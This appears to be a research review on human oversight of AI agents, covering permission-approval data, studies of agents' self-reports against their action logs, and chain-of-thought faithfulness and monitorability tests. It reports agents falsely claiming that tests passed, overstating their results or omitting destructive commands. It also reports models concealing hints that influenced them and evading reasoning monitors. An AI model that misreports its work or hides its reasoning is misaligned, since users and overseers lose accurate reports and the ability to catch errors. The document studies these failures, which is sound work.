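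Anthropic concludes that people change how they oversee agents as they gain experience. New users approve each action, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, which Anthropic takes as a sign of "some form of active monitoring".

Experienced users plausibly change how they oversee agents, but the figures don't show that they pay more attention. A new user can stop a bad action by refusing permission, while someone who has turned off permission requests has to interrupt the agent. Some of the extra interruptions may therefore replace refusals.

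An interruption also doesn't show that the user was reading the trace. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, which a user might notice from the time elapsed. In 7%, users already had enough help, in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% they had changed their minds about what they wanted. Interruptions in the first group are the most likely to come from reading the trace, but a user could also have remembered something they had left out of the request.

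The figures also don't show how many of the other 91% of turns users watched. A 9% interruption rate could come from a user who watches every turn and interrupts one in eleven, or from a user who looks at only one turn in five and interrupts just under half of those.

The experienced users may also have been different from the start. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then must have averaged about five a day. Anthropic also mentions that experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more input, and that some people may just have been changing a setting they disliked, because the product asked for approval by default.

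Fewer interventions can also be a good sign. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. We therefore can't judge how well people oversee agents by counting interventions unless we also know how many errors there were to catch.

### What a 97% approval rate means

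Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of individual permission requests but reject 39% of plans. Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier Anthropic figure of 93% for permission approvals. Anthropic published the newer figures to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with "auto mode", in which a classifier checks each action and blocks dangerous ones, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly.

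Users could read every request carefully and still approve 97% of them, because 97% may be for harmless commands. Anthropic accepts that most requests are probably routine. The rejection rate for plans is also ambiguous, because users may reject a plan just to ask for a different approach. Still, the contrast between the two rates fits what the developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues about putting their effort into planning.

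Anthropic also commissioned an experiment that gives much better evidence, because the researchers knew which request people should have refused. An outside company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with the agent. Once per session, the company replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused six of the 116 commands the classifier missed.

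Testers refused about 17% of requests early in a session, while those who had already seen at least 50 requests refused about 5%. This fits the approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe, but the difference could also arise because people who click quickly see more requests.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer whose files were at risk. Still, only 13.6% refused a clearly dangerous command, which is hard to reconcile with the survey by Salerno and colleagues, in which 48% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully. If about half of the testers had done so, far more should have refused.

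Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026, unless users or administrators had chosen otherwise. The February figures therefore date from when the product asked for approval by default. Many users now see far fewer approval requests, and what they notice depends more on what they choose to read. Users still need to read the agent's work, because the classifier targets actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment, and it could easily pass a programming change that is safe to run but wrong.

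### Whether people check less over time

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that agents had submitted to public software projects. Across 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The average number of comments on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last.

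Approval of changes written by humans fell in the same projects, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, meaning that people inspect less closely after repeated good experiences. They argue that someone who had merely learned to trust the agents would approve more changes but inspect them just as closely.

That argument is weak because better code gives a reviewer less to comment on, and someone with good reason to trust an agent might sensibly spend less time on its work. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality, so they can't rule out that the agents improved. To show that oversight had got worse, they would need to know whether reviewers were letting more defects through.

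People's attention can also fall during a single task. In *I'm Not Reading All of That* (Catalan, Monderin and colleagues, 2026), four software engineers used an agent called Cline to write a script that copied data between spreadsheets. All four engaged closely with the task during planning. While the agent worked, two of them looked around the room, and a third made the remark in the paper's title. Afterwards, none could say how many functions the script contained, and only two understood what the first function did.

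The study had four participants and no comparison group, so it can't show how common this is or whether a different display would help. Even a careful reviewer might forget the number of functions. All four participants ended up with a spreadsheet that looked right to them, and checking that may be enough for a small script that nobody will use again.

### When a correct result is not enough

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, Data & Society, 2026), the laboratory primer mentioned earlier, describes a case where the problem wasn't visible in the final result. The laboratory's biologists and computer scientists test agents such as Claude Code and Codex on ordinary research tasks. They examine the results, traces and logs afterwards rather than watching continuously.

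In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those figures across the group. The agent's answer was close enough to the correct one to pass, but when the researchers reviewed its steps, they found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group.

Suppose three flies move at 8, 12 and 16 millimetres per second, an average of 12. An agent that measured only the second fly would also report 12, but it would have reported 16 if it had picked the third. The laboratory's agent happened to pick a fly close to the average, so checking the answer could not expose the mistake. This is a strong reason to review the process when people will reuse a method or need to defend it. However, the team was there to evaluate agents, so it had more time and reason to review the process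 than most users have.

The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, also had a quick way to check another task, classifying a fly's leg movements. He looked at a graph of the positions of the fly's left and right legs. The legs move in opposite directions when a fly walks, so if the lines on the graph don't alternate, something has already gone wrong.

Passi and Singh recommend that developers design displays around a few telling signs like this instead of showing everything. This works well for users who know what to look for, but the right sign depends on the subject, and the agent's developer may not know it. A sign can also look right when there is an error. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can attach every label to the wrong video frame, and the legs on the graph would still alternate.

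### People who are not programmers

There is much less evidence about how people outside software engineering oversee agents. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the agent actions that Anthropic sampled from its business customers for the February study, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. Anthropic points out that software is unusually easy to test. In law, medicine or finance, checking an agent's work may take much more effort.

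Anthropic later analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions to study whether people without formal coding experience can direct an agent through complex technical work. This is slightly different from studying whether watching the agent's steps helps, since someone could get a good result without ever reading the trace.

The closest evidence comes from interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held with eight students and four working professionals before their programming experiment. The interviewees regularly used AI for programming, writing, learning and finding information. They checked its work less when little was at stake, when they were in a hurry, or when the AI had done well before. Some did this deliberately, but one said that when busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly." Another became more careful after an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

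One interviewee said that even a long exchange could be mindless if the replies were mostly "yes", "no" or "this did not work, fix this". This is another reason not to treat interruptions as evidence that people are reading. The researchers asked specifically about times when people accepted an AI's work without checking it carefully, so the interviews can't show how often this happens. The interviews also covered AI use in general, not just agents that display a trace.

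### When it makes sense to ignore a trace

In interviews, people can explain why they skip a trace, and usage data can show how often they approve or interrupt. Neither method can show whether people catch more errors with a display than without it. Interviewees can't report mistakes they never noticed. A company could compare runs where users opened the full trace with runs where they didn't, but people probably open it when something looks wrong, so the runs they inspect would contain more errors even if the display were very helpful. A fairer test would give a fuller display to randomly chosen users and count the errors left uncorrected in both groups.

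Skipping the trace is often sensible, because reading it can take longer than doing the task. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that had to find which two birthplaces of American presidents were farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

As a rough rule, a trace is worth reading if reading it takes less time than it can be expected to save. Suppose that in 5% of tasks an agent makes an error the user would otherwise miss, and that reading the trace would lead the user to correct 40% of those errors. If each error takes an hour to fix later, reading saves an average of 1.2 minutes per task (0.05 × 0.4 × 60), so a trace that takes five minutes to read isn't worth it. If each error takes 16 hours to fix, reading saves about 19 minutes per task and is well worth it.

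The comparison should also include easier checks. The museum family could ignore the trace and spend ten seconds reading the date on the confirmation page. Similarly, a developer who doesn't know Go may gain little from reading Go code and would do better to ask someone who knows it.

The error rate is the hardest number for users to estimate, because silent errors make them think everything went well. Users could closely check a few randomly chosen runs, but they would learn slowly. Even if someone checked 20 runs perfectly and found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. A family that books one outing a month would need 20 months to learn that much, while a developer could test thousands of bookings and publish the result.

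## Comparing agents' own accounts with their action logs

People who skip most of a trace usually still read the agent's closing message. How safely they can rely on it depends on how well it matches what the agent did. Researchers can check this without recruiting participants, by comparing the message with the harness's own log of the agent's actions.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares agents' own accounts with their action logs in 5,851 programming sessions. The sessions come from SWE-chat, a public collection created by Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) that has since grown to almost 18,000 sessions. Developers contribute by installing Entire.io, a tool that saves their conversations with an agent, and every action the agent takes, alongside their public code. These developers are early adopters, and 83% of the sessions in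 the study came from Claude Code.

### Three measures and a worked example

A language model picked out the planned steps and reported claims from the agent's prose. The researchers sorted these and the logged actions into six types, such as reading, writing (creating or editing a file) and executing (running a command). They then calculated three measures. In the formulas, LCS stands for longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of items that two lists share in the same order, with gaps allowed.

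| Measure | Question | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | How much of the log does the self-report leave out? | 1 − (actions that a claim refers to ÷ all actions) |
| Divergence | How far did the agent depart from its plan? | 1 − (LCS of plan and log ÷ steps in the plan) |
| Repair index | Is the self-report closer to the plan or to the log? | (LCS of report and plan ÷ claims) − (LCS of report and log ÷ claims) |

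The repair index runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when the self-report is closer to the plan.

Suppose the museum hires a developer to fix the ticket page that kept resetting the date, and the developer gives the job to an agent. The agent plans to read the page's code, change it and run the tests. It then takes ten actions:

| Action | Type |
|---|---|
| 1. Open the ticket page's code | Read |
| 2. Open the calendar's code | Read |
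| 3. Open the file of tests | Read |
| 4. Start the website to see the fault | Execute |
| 5. Open the error messages | Read |
| 6. Find where the code sets the date | Read |
| 7. Change the ticket page's code | Write |
| 8. Reread the new code | Read |
| 9. Correct a slip in it | Write |
| 10. Reread it again | Read |

The agent reports that it has changed the ticket page to keep the date, and that all tests pass.

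The first claim matches action 7, but the second matches no action because the agent never ran the tests. The claims therefore cover one action in ten, so omission is 0.9.

The plan was to read, write, then execute. The log contains a read followed by a write, but the only execute comes before both writes, so at most two of the three planned steps appear in the planned order. Divergence is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33.

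The self-report amounts to two steps, write and then execute. The plan matches both in order, for a score of 2/2, and the log matches only one, for a score of 1/2. The repair index is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the report is closer to what the agent planned to do than to what it did.

### Which omissions matter

The self-reports from real sessions omitted an average of 90.6% of the agents' actions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also gave a language model each self-report on its own and asked which types of action it implied. The model's lists scored 0.20 against the real logs on F1, which penalises both invented and missing actions. The researchers describe this as recovering about a fifth of the log.

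Both figures mostly reflect how short the reports are. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims. Since the method matches each claim to at most one action, four claims can cover at most 7% of 59 actions. Even if all four were correct, the report would have an omission score of 0.93 and an F1 of 0.13. In the invented session, the claim about changing the ticket page describes both edits but is matched to only one.

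Users don't need to be told that an agent reread a file, but an omission matters if the missing information would change what they do next, as when an agent deletes a folder or replaces a missing price with a guess. A self-report that covers 9% of the log could include every deletion, while one that covers half could leave out the only one. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that 1,148 of the 355,942 logged actions looked like commands that are hard to undo, such as deleting a folder and everything in it. They do not report how many of those the agents mentioned, which would have been more useful than the overall omission rate.

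*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) tested for omissions of this more serious kind by giving 14 combinations of model and harness six small programming tasks, three times each. Among other things, Parikh counted runs in which the agent claimed that tests passed without running any, ran a destructive command without mentioning it, or edited files and then wrote almost nothing. Google's Gemini CLI did one of these in 5 of its 18 runs and Claude Code in 2. Most combinations never did, which is encouraging, although a combination with 18 clean runs could still have a true rate of about 15%.

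### Reports that drift towards the plan

Agents abandoned an average of 28% of their planned steps. The repair index is positive when an agent's self-report is closer to its plan than its log is. Across the 2,327 sessions with a plan, a log and a self-report, the median index was zero and 39% of sessions had a positive one, so self-reports were not generally closer to the plan. But the index was higher in sessions where the agent diverged more from its plan. A session with divergence 0.5 higher than another's had an index about 0.39 higher on average (a slope of 0.77). Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich conclude that when an agent departs from its plan, its self-report matches the plan more closely than its actions did.

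Differences in length between the plan, log and report explain little of this pattern. They could have produced it, because a log of 59 actions will contain almost any short series of steps somewhere, unlike a six-step plan. But when the researchers adjusted for all three lengths, the slope fell only slightly, to 0.73.

The formulas themselves have a more serious problem. If an agent follows its plan exactly, the log contains every planned step in order. Anything the self-report shares with the plan must then also appear in the log, so the repair index cannot be above zero. Once the agent departs from the plan, the index can be positive. It could therefore rise with divergence even if agents ignored their plans when writing reports, and adjusting for length doesn't remove this effect. A fairer test would pair each plan and log with a report of similar length from an unrelated session and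 see how much of the slope remained. The drift is plausible, and the invented session shows how it could happen, but we don't know how large it is.

The study was designed to test an older idea about plans. In the early 1980s the anthropologist Lucy Suchman worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, where colleagues wanted to build a help system for a photocopier that customers found too complicated. As Suchman recalls in *Human-Machine Reconfigurations*, they based it on a view then common in AI, that people act by forming a plan and carrying it out. Suchman filmed scientists struggling with the machine and came to a different view. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985), Suchman compares a plan to a map, which leaves out most of the terrain because the traveller can also look around, and which doesn't control the journey. Suchman also argues that people use plans to reconstruct their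 actions afterwards, which can make the actions look more orderly than they were. The psychologists Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon replied in 1993 that plans do control action and that departures from them are exceptions.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich think their results fit Suchman's account. Agents often departed from their plans, and whether they did so had no detectable link to whether the developer later changed the agent's code (odds ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.35). But someone who agrees with Vera and Simon could reply that the agent read the code, made a better plan and followed that one. The data give this reply some support. Some agents stated plans both in a formal task list, usually early on, and in prose, usually after reading some code, and the two versions often didn't match (F1 of 0.28). Evidence about language models also can't settle how people act.

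Whoever was right, an agent may do something quite different from the plan a user read, and may do it well. The plan was therefore not a reliable record of the work for the developers who treated it as one.

### "All tests pass"

In one of the real sessions, the agent wrote "All tests pass," but it had never run them. The twelve actions in its log were reading files and searching the text of the tests. In another session, the agent reported sending its changes to the shared copy of the code, but the log contained no command that would do so. A false claim like these is worse than an omission because it gives the user a reason to stop checking.

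It is hard to tell from this study how often agents make claims that their logs don't support. The researchers used a language model to judge the claims that simple matching rules couldn't settle, and the resulting rate of unsupported claims was 35%. They then checked 99 of the model's verdicts by hand. The model had judged 66 of these claims supported, while the human reviewer judged 36 supported. The two agreed 56% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.185, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

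For this reason Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich draw no conclusion from the 35%. They suggest that the true rate is higher, because the model accepted 37 claims that the person rejected and rejected only seven that the person accepted. That seems likely, but the 99 claims can't be used to correct the figure. They were among the harder ones to match, and a command can also be missing from a log because the agent or the user ran it elsewhere.

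*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) provides a better estimate. People checked the claims in 435 reports from randomly chosen SWE-chat sessions against the conversation and log up to each report. In 162 of the reports (37%), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the records supported. This is a share of reports, so it isn't comparable with the 35% of claims. The paper's accuracy figures for its detection software imply that roughly a fifth of the individual claims were false or unsupported.

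The study also examined 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong after a user challenged them. Of these, 69% overstated what the agent had achieved, though many of the agents had done real work. One merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and wrote "Done." But it had uploaded the result to a different place from the one the user's merge request tracked, so the request was unchanged. A user who checked only that the tests had run would have missed this.

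Agents seem more reliable when they admit to problems. *AgentSWE* (2026) tested how well coding agents build other agents, and compared the builders' reports with the record. In all nine unsupported reports, the agent claimed the work was complete. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports in which the agent admitted it had failed or only partly finished. The sample is small, but the results suggest that a user with little time should focus on checking claims of success.

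### The errors users complained about

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 20,574 programming sessions from 1,639 code repositories. More than a quarter of the sessions came from SWE-chat, so the results overlap with those of the two studies above. A language model searched the conversations for episodes in which an agent departed from what the user had asked for or meant, and the user objected. It found 16,118 such episodes, which took seven main forms. An episode could take more than one form, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

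| Form of misalignment | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking a stated constraint | 38.3% | The user asks for a minimal database change and gets a full migration |
| Misreading what the user meant | 27.0% | The user asks for pages and gets endless scrolling |
| Inaccurate self-reporting | 22.6% | The agent reports a finished feature that fails at once |
| Faulty code | 17.8% | The agent adds a test that expects the wrong answer |
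| Misdiagnosing the project | 11.6% | The agent blames outdated settings for errors in the code |
| Doing more than the user asked | 10.2% | The user asks why a slide is landscape and the agent changes it |
| Malformed commands | 2.9% | The agent uses a command format the computer doesn't accept |

In one case of inaccurate self-reporting, a user asked an agent to recheck a task item by item and confirm that the feature worked. The agent replied that all ten items were in place and that everything worked from start to finish. The user then tried the feature and got an error because the database lacked a column the feature needed.

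Across all seven forms, 90.5% of episodes only wasted the user's effort or reduced their trust, 8.4% did damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 episodes did damage that was hard to reverse. Yang and colleagues found that dealing with a false report the agent had admitted took an average of 4.3 further turns by the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were three turns and 5.6 minutes. These figures don't measure the user's own working time.

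Tang and colleagues also report that 91.5% of visible resolutions came after the user pushed back. But they could see a resolution in only 9.3% of episodes, because users rarely write to say that a problem has gone away. The study also counted an episode only if the user had objected, so it left out any mistake an agent corrected before anyone complained. The 91.5% figure shows that agents seldom fixed these problems unprompted, but not how often they catch their own mistakes in general.

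The same rule excludes every error the user never noticed. Inaccurate self-reporting accounts for about 3,640 episodes, so users objected to a false report in at most 18% of sessions, the share if each episode came from a different session. Yang and colleagues examined one report from each session, whether or not a user had complained, and found false or unsupported claims in 37% of them. Their sample was different and some of those claims were too minor to object to, but the gap suggests that users don't object to many false claims.

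Inaccurate self-reporting also made up a growing share of episodes between February 2025 and April 2026. Episodes of all kinds became less frequent over the same period, so the growing share doesn't mean that agents misreported their work more often. When the researchers analyzed agents in code editors and command-line agents separately, the rise in share was not statistically significant in either group.

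### Tying each claim to evidence

If agents' self-reports can't be trusted on their own, software could show the evidence next to each claim. HANSEL did something similar for web searches by reopening the pages an answer depended on.

*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a system for longer technical tasks that runs alongside the agent and copies its messages, tool calls and results. A language model then groups these records into units of work and draws labelled links between them. A link might show that an edit "produces" a file, that a test run checked the file, or that the result "supports" a claim in the final message. The user can follow the links from the claim back to the original record.

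Kim and colleagues tried LEDGER on two tasks, analysing air-quality data and adding a function to a software library. In the second task, the agent's first version passed its tests, but the agent then noticed that it hadn't handled missing data properly, changed the code, added a test and ran the tests again. Its final message mentioned one passing run, but the links showed which test had covered which behaviour. Kim and colleagues report no accuracy figures and did not test whether LEDGER helps people find errors. They also warn that the model may draw the wrong links. If it linked "all tests pass" to the moment when the agent started the museum's website, the claim would appear supported when it wasn't, much as with the green check marks that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues based on the agent's own account.

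Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, instead trained a model to cite its evidence as it writes. The model answers questions about pictures using tools that read text, count objects or search the web. For each sentence, it names the tool result it relied on and states whether the sentence quotes that result, condenses it or draws an inference from it. During training, the model earned a reward according to this formula:

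reward = correct × traceable × (w₀ + w₁ × cited tool calls ÷ all tool calls)

The first two terms are either 0 or 1, and w₀ and w₁ are fixed weights. A correct answer with one invalid citation therefore earned nothing, and a model that made four tool calls and cited two of them earned less than one that made two and cited both.

On 2,550 test questions, TRACER answered 78.2% correctly, compared with 70.9% for the same model trained to use tools without citing them, and it made 30% fewer tool calls. The citations account for only part of the improvement, since TRACER scored 73.6% before the reward stage, which the comparison model did not go through. The final version scored 93.6% on citation validity, but another language model did much of the checking. The developers note that a valid citation shows that the evidence supports a sentence, not that the model used the evidence to reach its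 answer. Answering questions about pictures is also very different from a session of 59 actions that change files.

A third approach checks the agent's report afterwards, without changing the agent. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which compares each claim in the report with the log. It found 87% of the false or unsupported claims in their sample, and 91% of its warnings were right. When they simply asked the same underlying model to find such claims, it caught 60%, and 79% of its warnings were right. They caution that FaithDetector and the people who labelled the claims may have made some of the same mistakes.

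All of these tools handle claims about actions more easily than claims about outcomes. A link to the edit supports "I changed the ticket page", but "The ticket page now keeps the date" needs a link to a check. Linking the second claim to the edit may mislead the user, because the agent did make the edit but it could still be wrong. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that about a third of the claims they extracted were about outcomes, and they suggest that interfaces should mark any outcome claim that has no check in the log.

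A reader who finds a check in the log also has to confirm that it tested what the agent claims. In *AgentSWE*, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program produced the required output, but the final file differed from every version it had run. An agent that Yang and colleagues studied reported that a new fix was "deployed and healthy" when the healthy result came from an older version. Another agent in their study tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program and assured the user that it would start normally, but it froze when the user tried it.

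In the museum booking, linking the agent's claim of a Saturday visit to the step where it selected Saturday would make the mistake look well documented, so the link has to go to the confirmation page instead.

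## Tests of whether displayed reasoning reflects how the model decides

The museum agent may have chosen 10:30 because that slot leaves a family with a small child enough time to travel, or because the museum's page marked it as the most popular. A user can't tell which from a single trace. A researcher can learn more by rerunning the task with the "most popular" label on a different slot.

### Planting a hint

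Suppose the agent picks 10:30 when the researcher removes the label, but picks 11:30 when the researcher marks that slot as the most popular and changes nothing else. If the result holds over several repeats, the label changed the agent's choice. Reasoning text that explains the new choice only by travel time is unfaithful because it leaves out the label's effect.

A score requires many such cases. If the label changes the agent's choice on 50 of 200 ticket sites, and the reasoning text includes this influence on 20 of those 50, the faithfulness score is 20 ÷ 50, or 40%. The other 150 sites don't count because the label had no visible influence there.

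Published tests mostly use exam questions, which have known answers. The test in *CRoS* (2026) starts with questions that the model answers correctly without help, then adds a hint pointing to a wrong answer. It counts only the cases where the model switches to that wrong answer, and a second model judges whether the reasoning text acknowledges the hint's influence. The questions are open-ended because, on a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that switched at random would pick the hinted answer a third of the time.

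It is difficult to judge whether a model's text admits to following a hint. A model might write that a professor favours answer D, say it will work the problem out independently, and then produce faulty working that arrives at D. The text mentions the hint but arguably doesn't admit to following it. In *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), three ways of scoring the same 10,276 cases gave faithfulness rates up to 12.9 points apart. For hints that appealed to someone's opinion, two of the methods agreed barely more often than chance (a kappa of 0.06).

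### What the hint tests found

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They nudged GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 towards particular answers, for instance by suggesting one or by making "A" the right answer to every worked example. Across 13 reasoning tasks, accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The nudge almost never appeared in the models' explanations, which gave other reasons for the wrong answers.

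Those models predate the ones trained specifically to reason at length before answering. Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two of these newer models in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The unfaithful reasoning was longer than the faithful reasoning, so length isn't a sign of openness. The researchers also trained models in settings that rewarded following a hint. The models learned to follow the hints but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

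Young tested the same six types of hint on DeepSeek-R1 and 11 other open-weight models, with 498 questions per model. The rate at which models reported the hints that influenced them ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on a model's family and training than on its size. Differences in scoring can't explain a 50-point spread, so some models do report hints much more often than others. But even the best model failed to report about one in ten of the hints that influenced it.

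Models were least likely to acknowledge hints that appealed to consistency (35.5% acknowledged) or to someone's opinion (53.9%). In everyday use, people often tell an agent what they expect it to find. A user who writes "I think the morning is cheaper" may unintentionally give the agent such a hint, and may later read its reasoning as independent support.

Whether a model omits a hint from its reasoning can also depend on whether the hint is harmful or helpful. Young describes a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If this pattern held more widely, reasoning text would be better at exposing bad influences than at explaining ordinary decisions. However, the study tested only one model on 445 puzzles, and the models that had learned to follow hints for a reward acknowledged them far less often.

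### Whether the written steps affect the answer

A hint test can show that reasoning text leaves something out, but not whether the steps it includes affected the answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* by altering the text and checking whether the answer changed.

In one of their questions, 30% of a fictional people, the Huhulians, own at least one television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model multiplied 0.3 by 0.24 and chose the right answer, 7.2%. The researchers then changed 24% to 20% in the model's written working and let it continue. It calculated 6%, which wasn't one of the options, and chose 4.67%. The original figure was still in the question, so the model had evidently relied on its written working.

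The researchers also cut the reasoning short after each sentence and asked the model to answer immediately. The last column below shows how often that answer differed from its answer with full reasoning, averaged over the cutoff points.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Answers that differed after a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 44% |
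| Logic questions from a civil service exam (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 26% |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 68% | 71% | 12% |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 96% | 96% | 2% |

On easy science questions, the model nearly always gave the same answer with or without its written reasoning. That reasoning could still be correct, but when the answer doesn't depend on the reasoning, the text is poor evidence of how the model decided. On the logic questions, by contrast, the written steps often changed the model's answer but hardly improved its accuracy.

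Lanham and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, and the model did no better than with no reasoning. This suggested that the model wasn't using the extra time for unwritten reasoning. On most tasks, larger models depended less on what they had written, probably because they could answer more of the questions without writing anything.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites later work by Boppana and colleagues, who used a model's internal activity to show that it sometimes settles on an answer early and keeps writing as if it were still deciding, which they call "reasoning theater". Someone watching this text live would think they were seeing the model decide, and might expect to be able to influence the decision.

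### When unfaithful text is still useful

Reasoning text can be worth reading even if it doesn't fully explain the model's decisions. *Monitorability* is a looser standard than faithfulness. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, defines it as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Reasoning text meets this standard to the extent that a reader can use it to predict or detect what the model does.

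The museum agent's remark that the date is already settled is wrong, and it doesn't show why the model overlooked the change to Friday. But a reader can infer from it that the agent is unlikely to check the date again before booking. A person or program that read the remark in time could check the date instead.

A faithful text can also be hard to monitor. If an agent accurately reports why it chose a slot, but does so in one line of a 40,000-word text, hardly anyone will find it.

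In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues propose three kinds of test for whether displayed reasoning reflects how a model decides. In these tests, according to *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), a second model, the monitor, reads the reasoning text without seeing the final answer and predicts something about that answer.

| Kind of test | What the monitor has to work out |
|---|---|
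| Intervention | Whether an outside influence, such as a planted hint, affected the answer |
| Process | Which steps the model took, such as which theorems it applied |
| Outcome | What the model will do, such as claim to have finished a task when it lacks the necessary information |

The outcome test is directly relevant to the false self-reports in coding sessions. If the reasoning text shows that an agent never found a price, software could warn the user before they read a confident summary. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* concludes that monitoring the reasoning text can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. It also found that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor, though it may not be easier for people to read themselves.

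These results are about monitoring software with access to the full text. A user who sees a five-line summary while doing something else will detect much less.

### Why difficult tasks get written down

A person can add 7 and 5 in their head but needs paper to multiply two six-digit numbers. Similarly, a model has to write down intermediate results and use them later when a task is too long to do internally, so anyone reading the text can see at least some of the work.

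The same thing happens with hints. If a hint says "the answer is the third option", a model can follow it without writing anything about it. If the hint instead says that the option's number is the remainder when 17 × 23 is divided by 4, it points to the same option, since the product is 391 and the remainder is 3. But a model that can't do this calculation internally has to write it out. Dhoot, in *Where does hint following and concealment arise*, reports this pattern in eleven models. They readily followed simple hints, even wrong ones, but wrote out their reasoning when using the hint required real computation.

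This helps explain how models can do badly on hint tests and still be fairly easy to monitor on hard tasks. Most planted hints are simple. A complicated harmful plan would take more reasoning, so it would be more likely to show up in the text.

The protection was always narrower for ordinary users. An agent can choose between three morning slots without written reasoning, so the museum agent could follow a "most popular" label without ever mentioning it. An agent could also pick the first search result or replace a missing price with a guess without saying so. Long runs consist largely of small choices like these, so the length of a task doesn't show how much written reasoning each choice needs.

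### Hard problems solved without writing

The protection also weakens as models learn to do more internally. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports AISI's tests of frontier models and concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

One test measures how hard a maths problem a model can solve without writing any working. AISI expresses the difficulty as the time a strong competition student would need. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about six minutes for models tested earlier.

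The figures are estimates of the problems' difficulty, not of how long the model took. Astra's figure may also be too high. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the model's release, quotes OpenAI's account of an earlier AISI assessment, which warned that the result could be inflated if the model had seen some of the problems in training. And a model that can solve a 40-minute maths problem internally can't necessarily plan 40 minutes of other work that way. But even if the true figure for Astra were only 15 minutes, it would still be two and a half times the earlier limit.

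Other developers have seen the same trend. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

### Control over what the text contains

A model could also write plenty of reasoning but leave out the part that matters. To test whether models can do this, researchers tell a model to keep certain content out of its reasoning, or to follow some other rule while writing it, and count how often it complies. They call this ability *controllability*, and a lower score is better for monitoring.

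In March 2026, OpenAI reported surprisingly low scores for several frontier models and called this good news. Later models have scored much higher. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's figures for Astra, which cover reasoning 750 to 1,250 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word).

| Model | Reasoning that followed the rule |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
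| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

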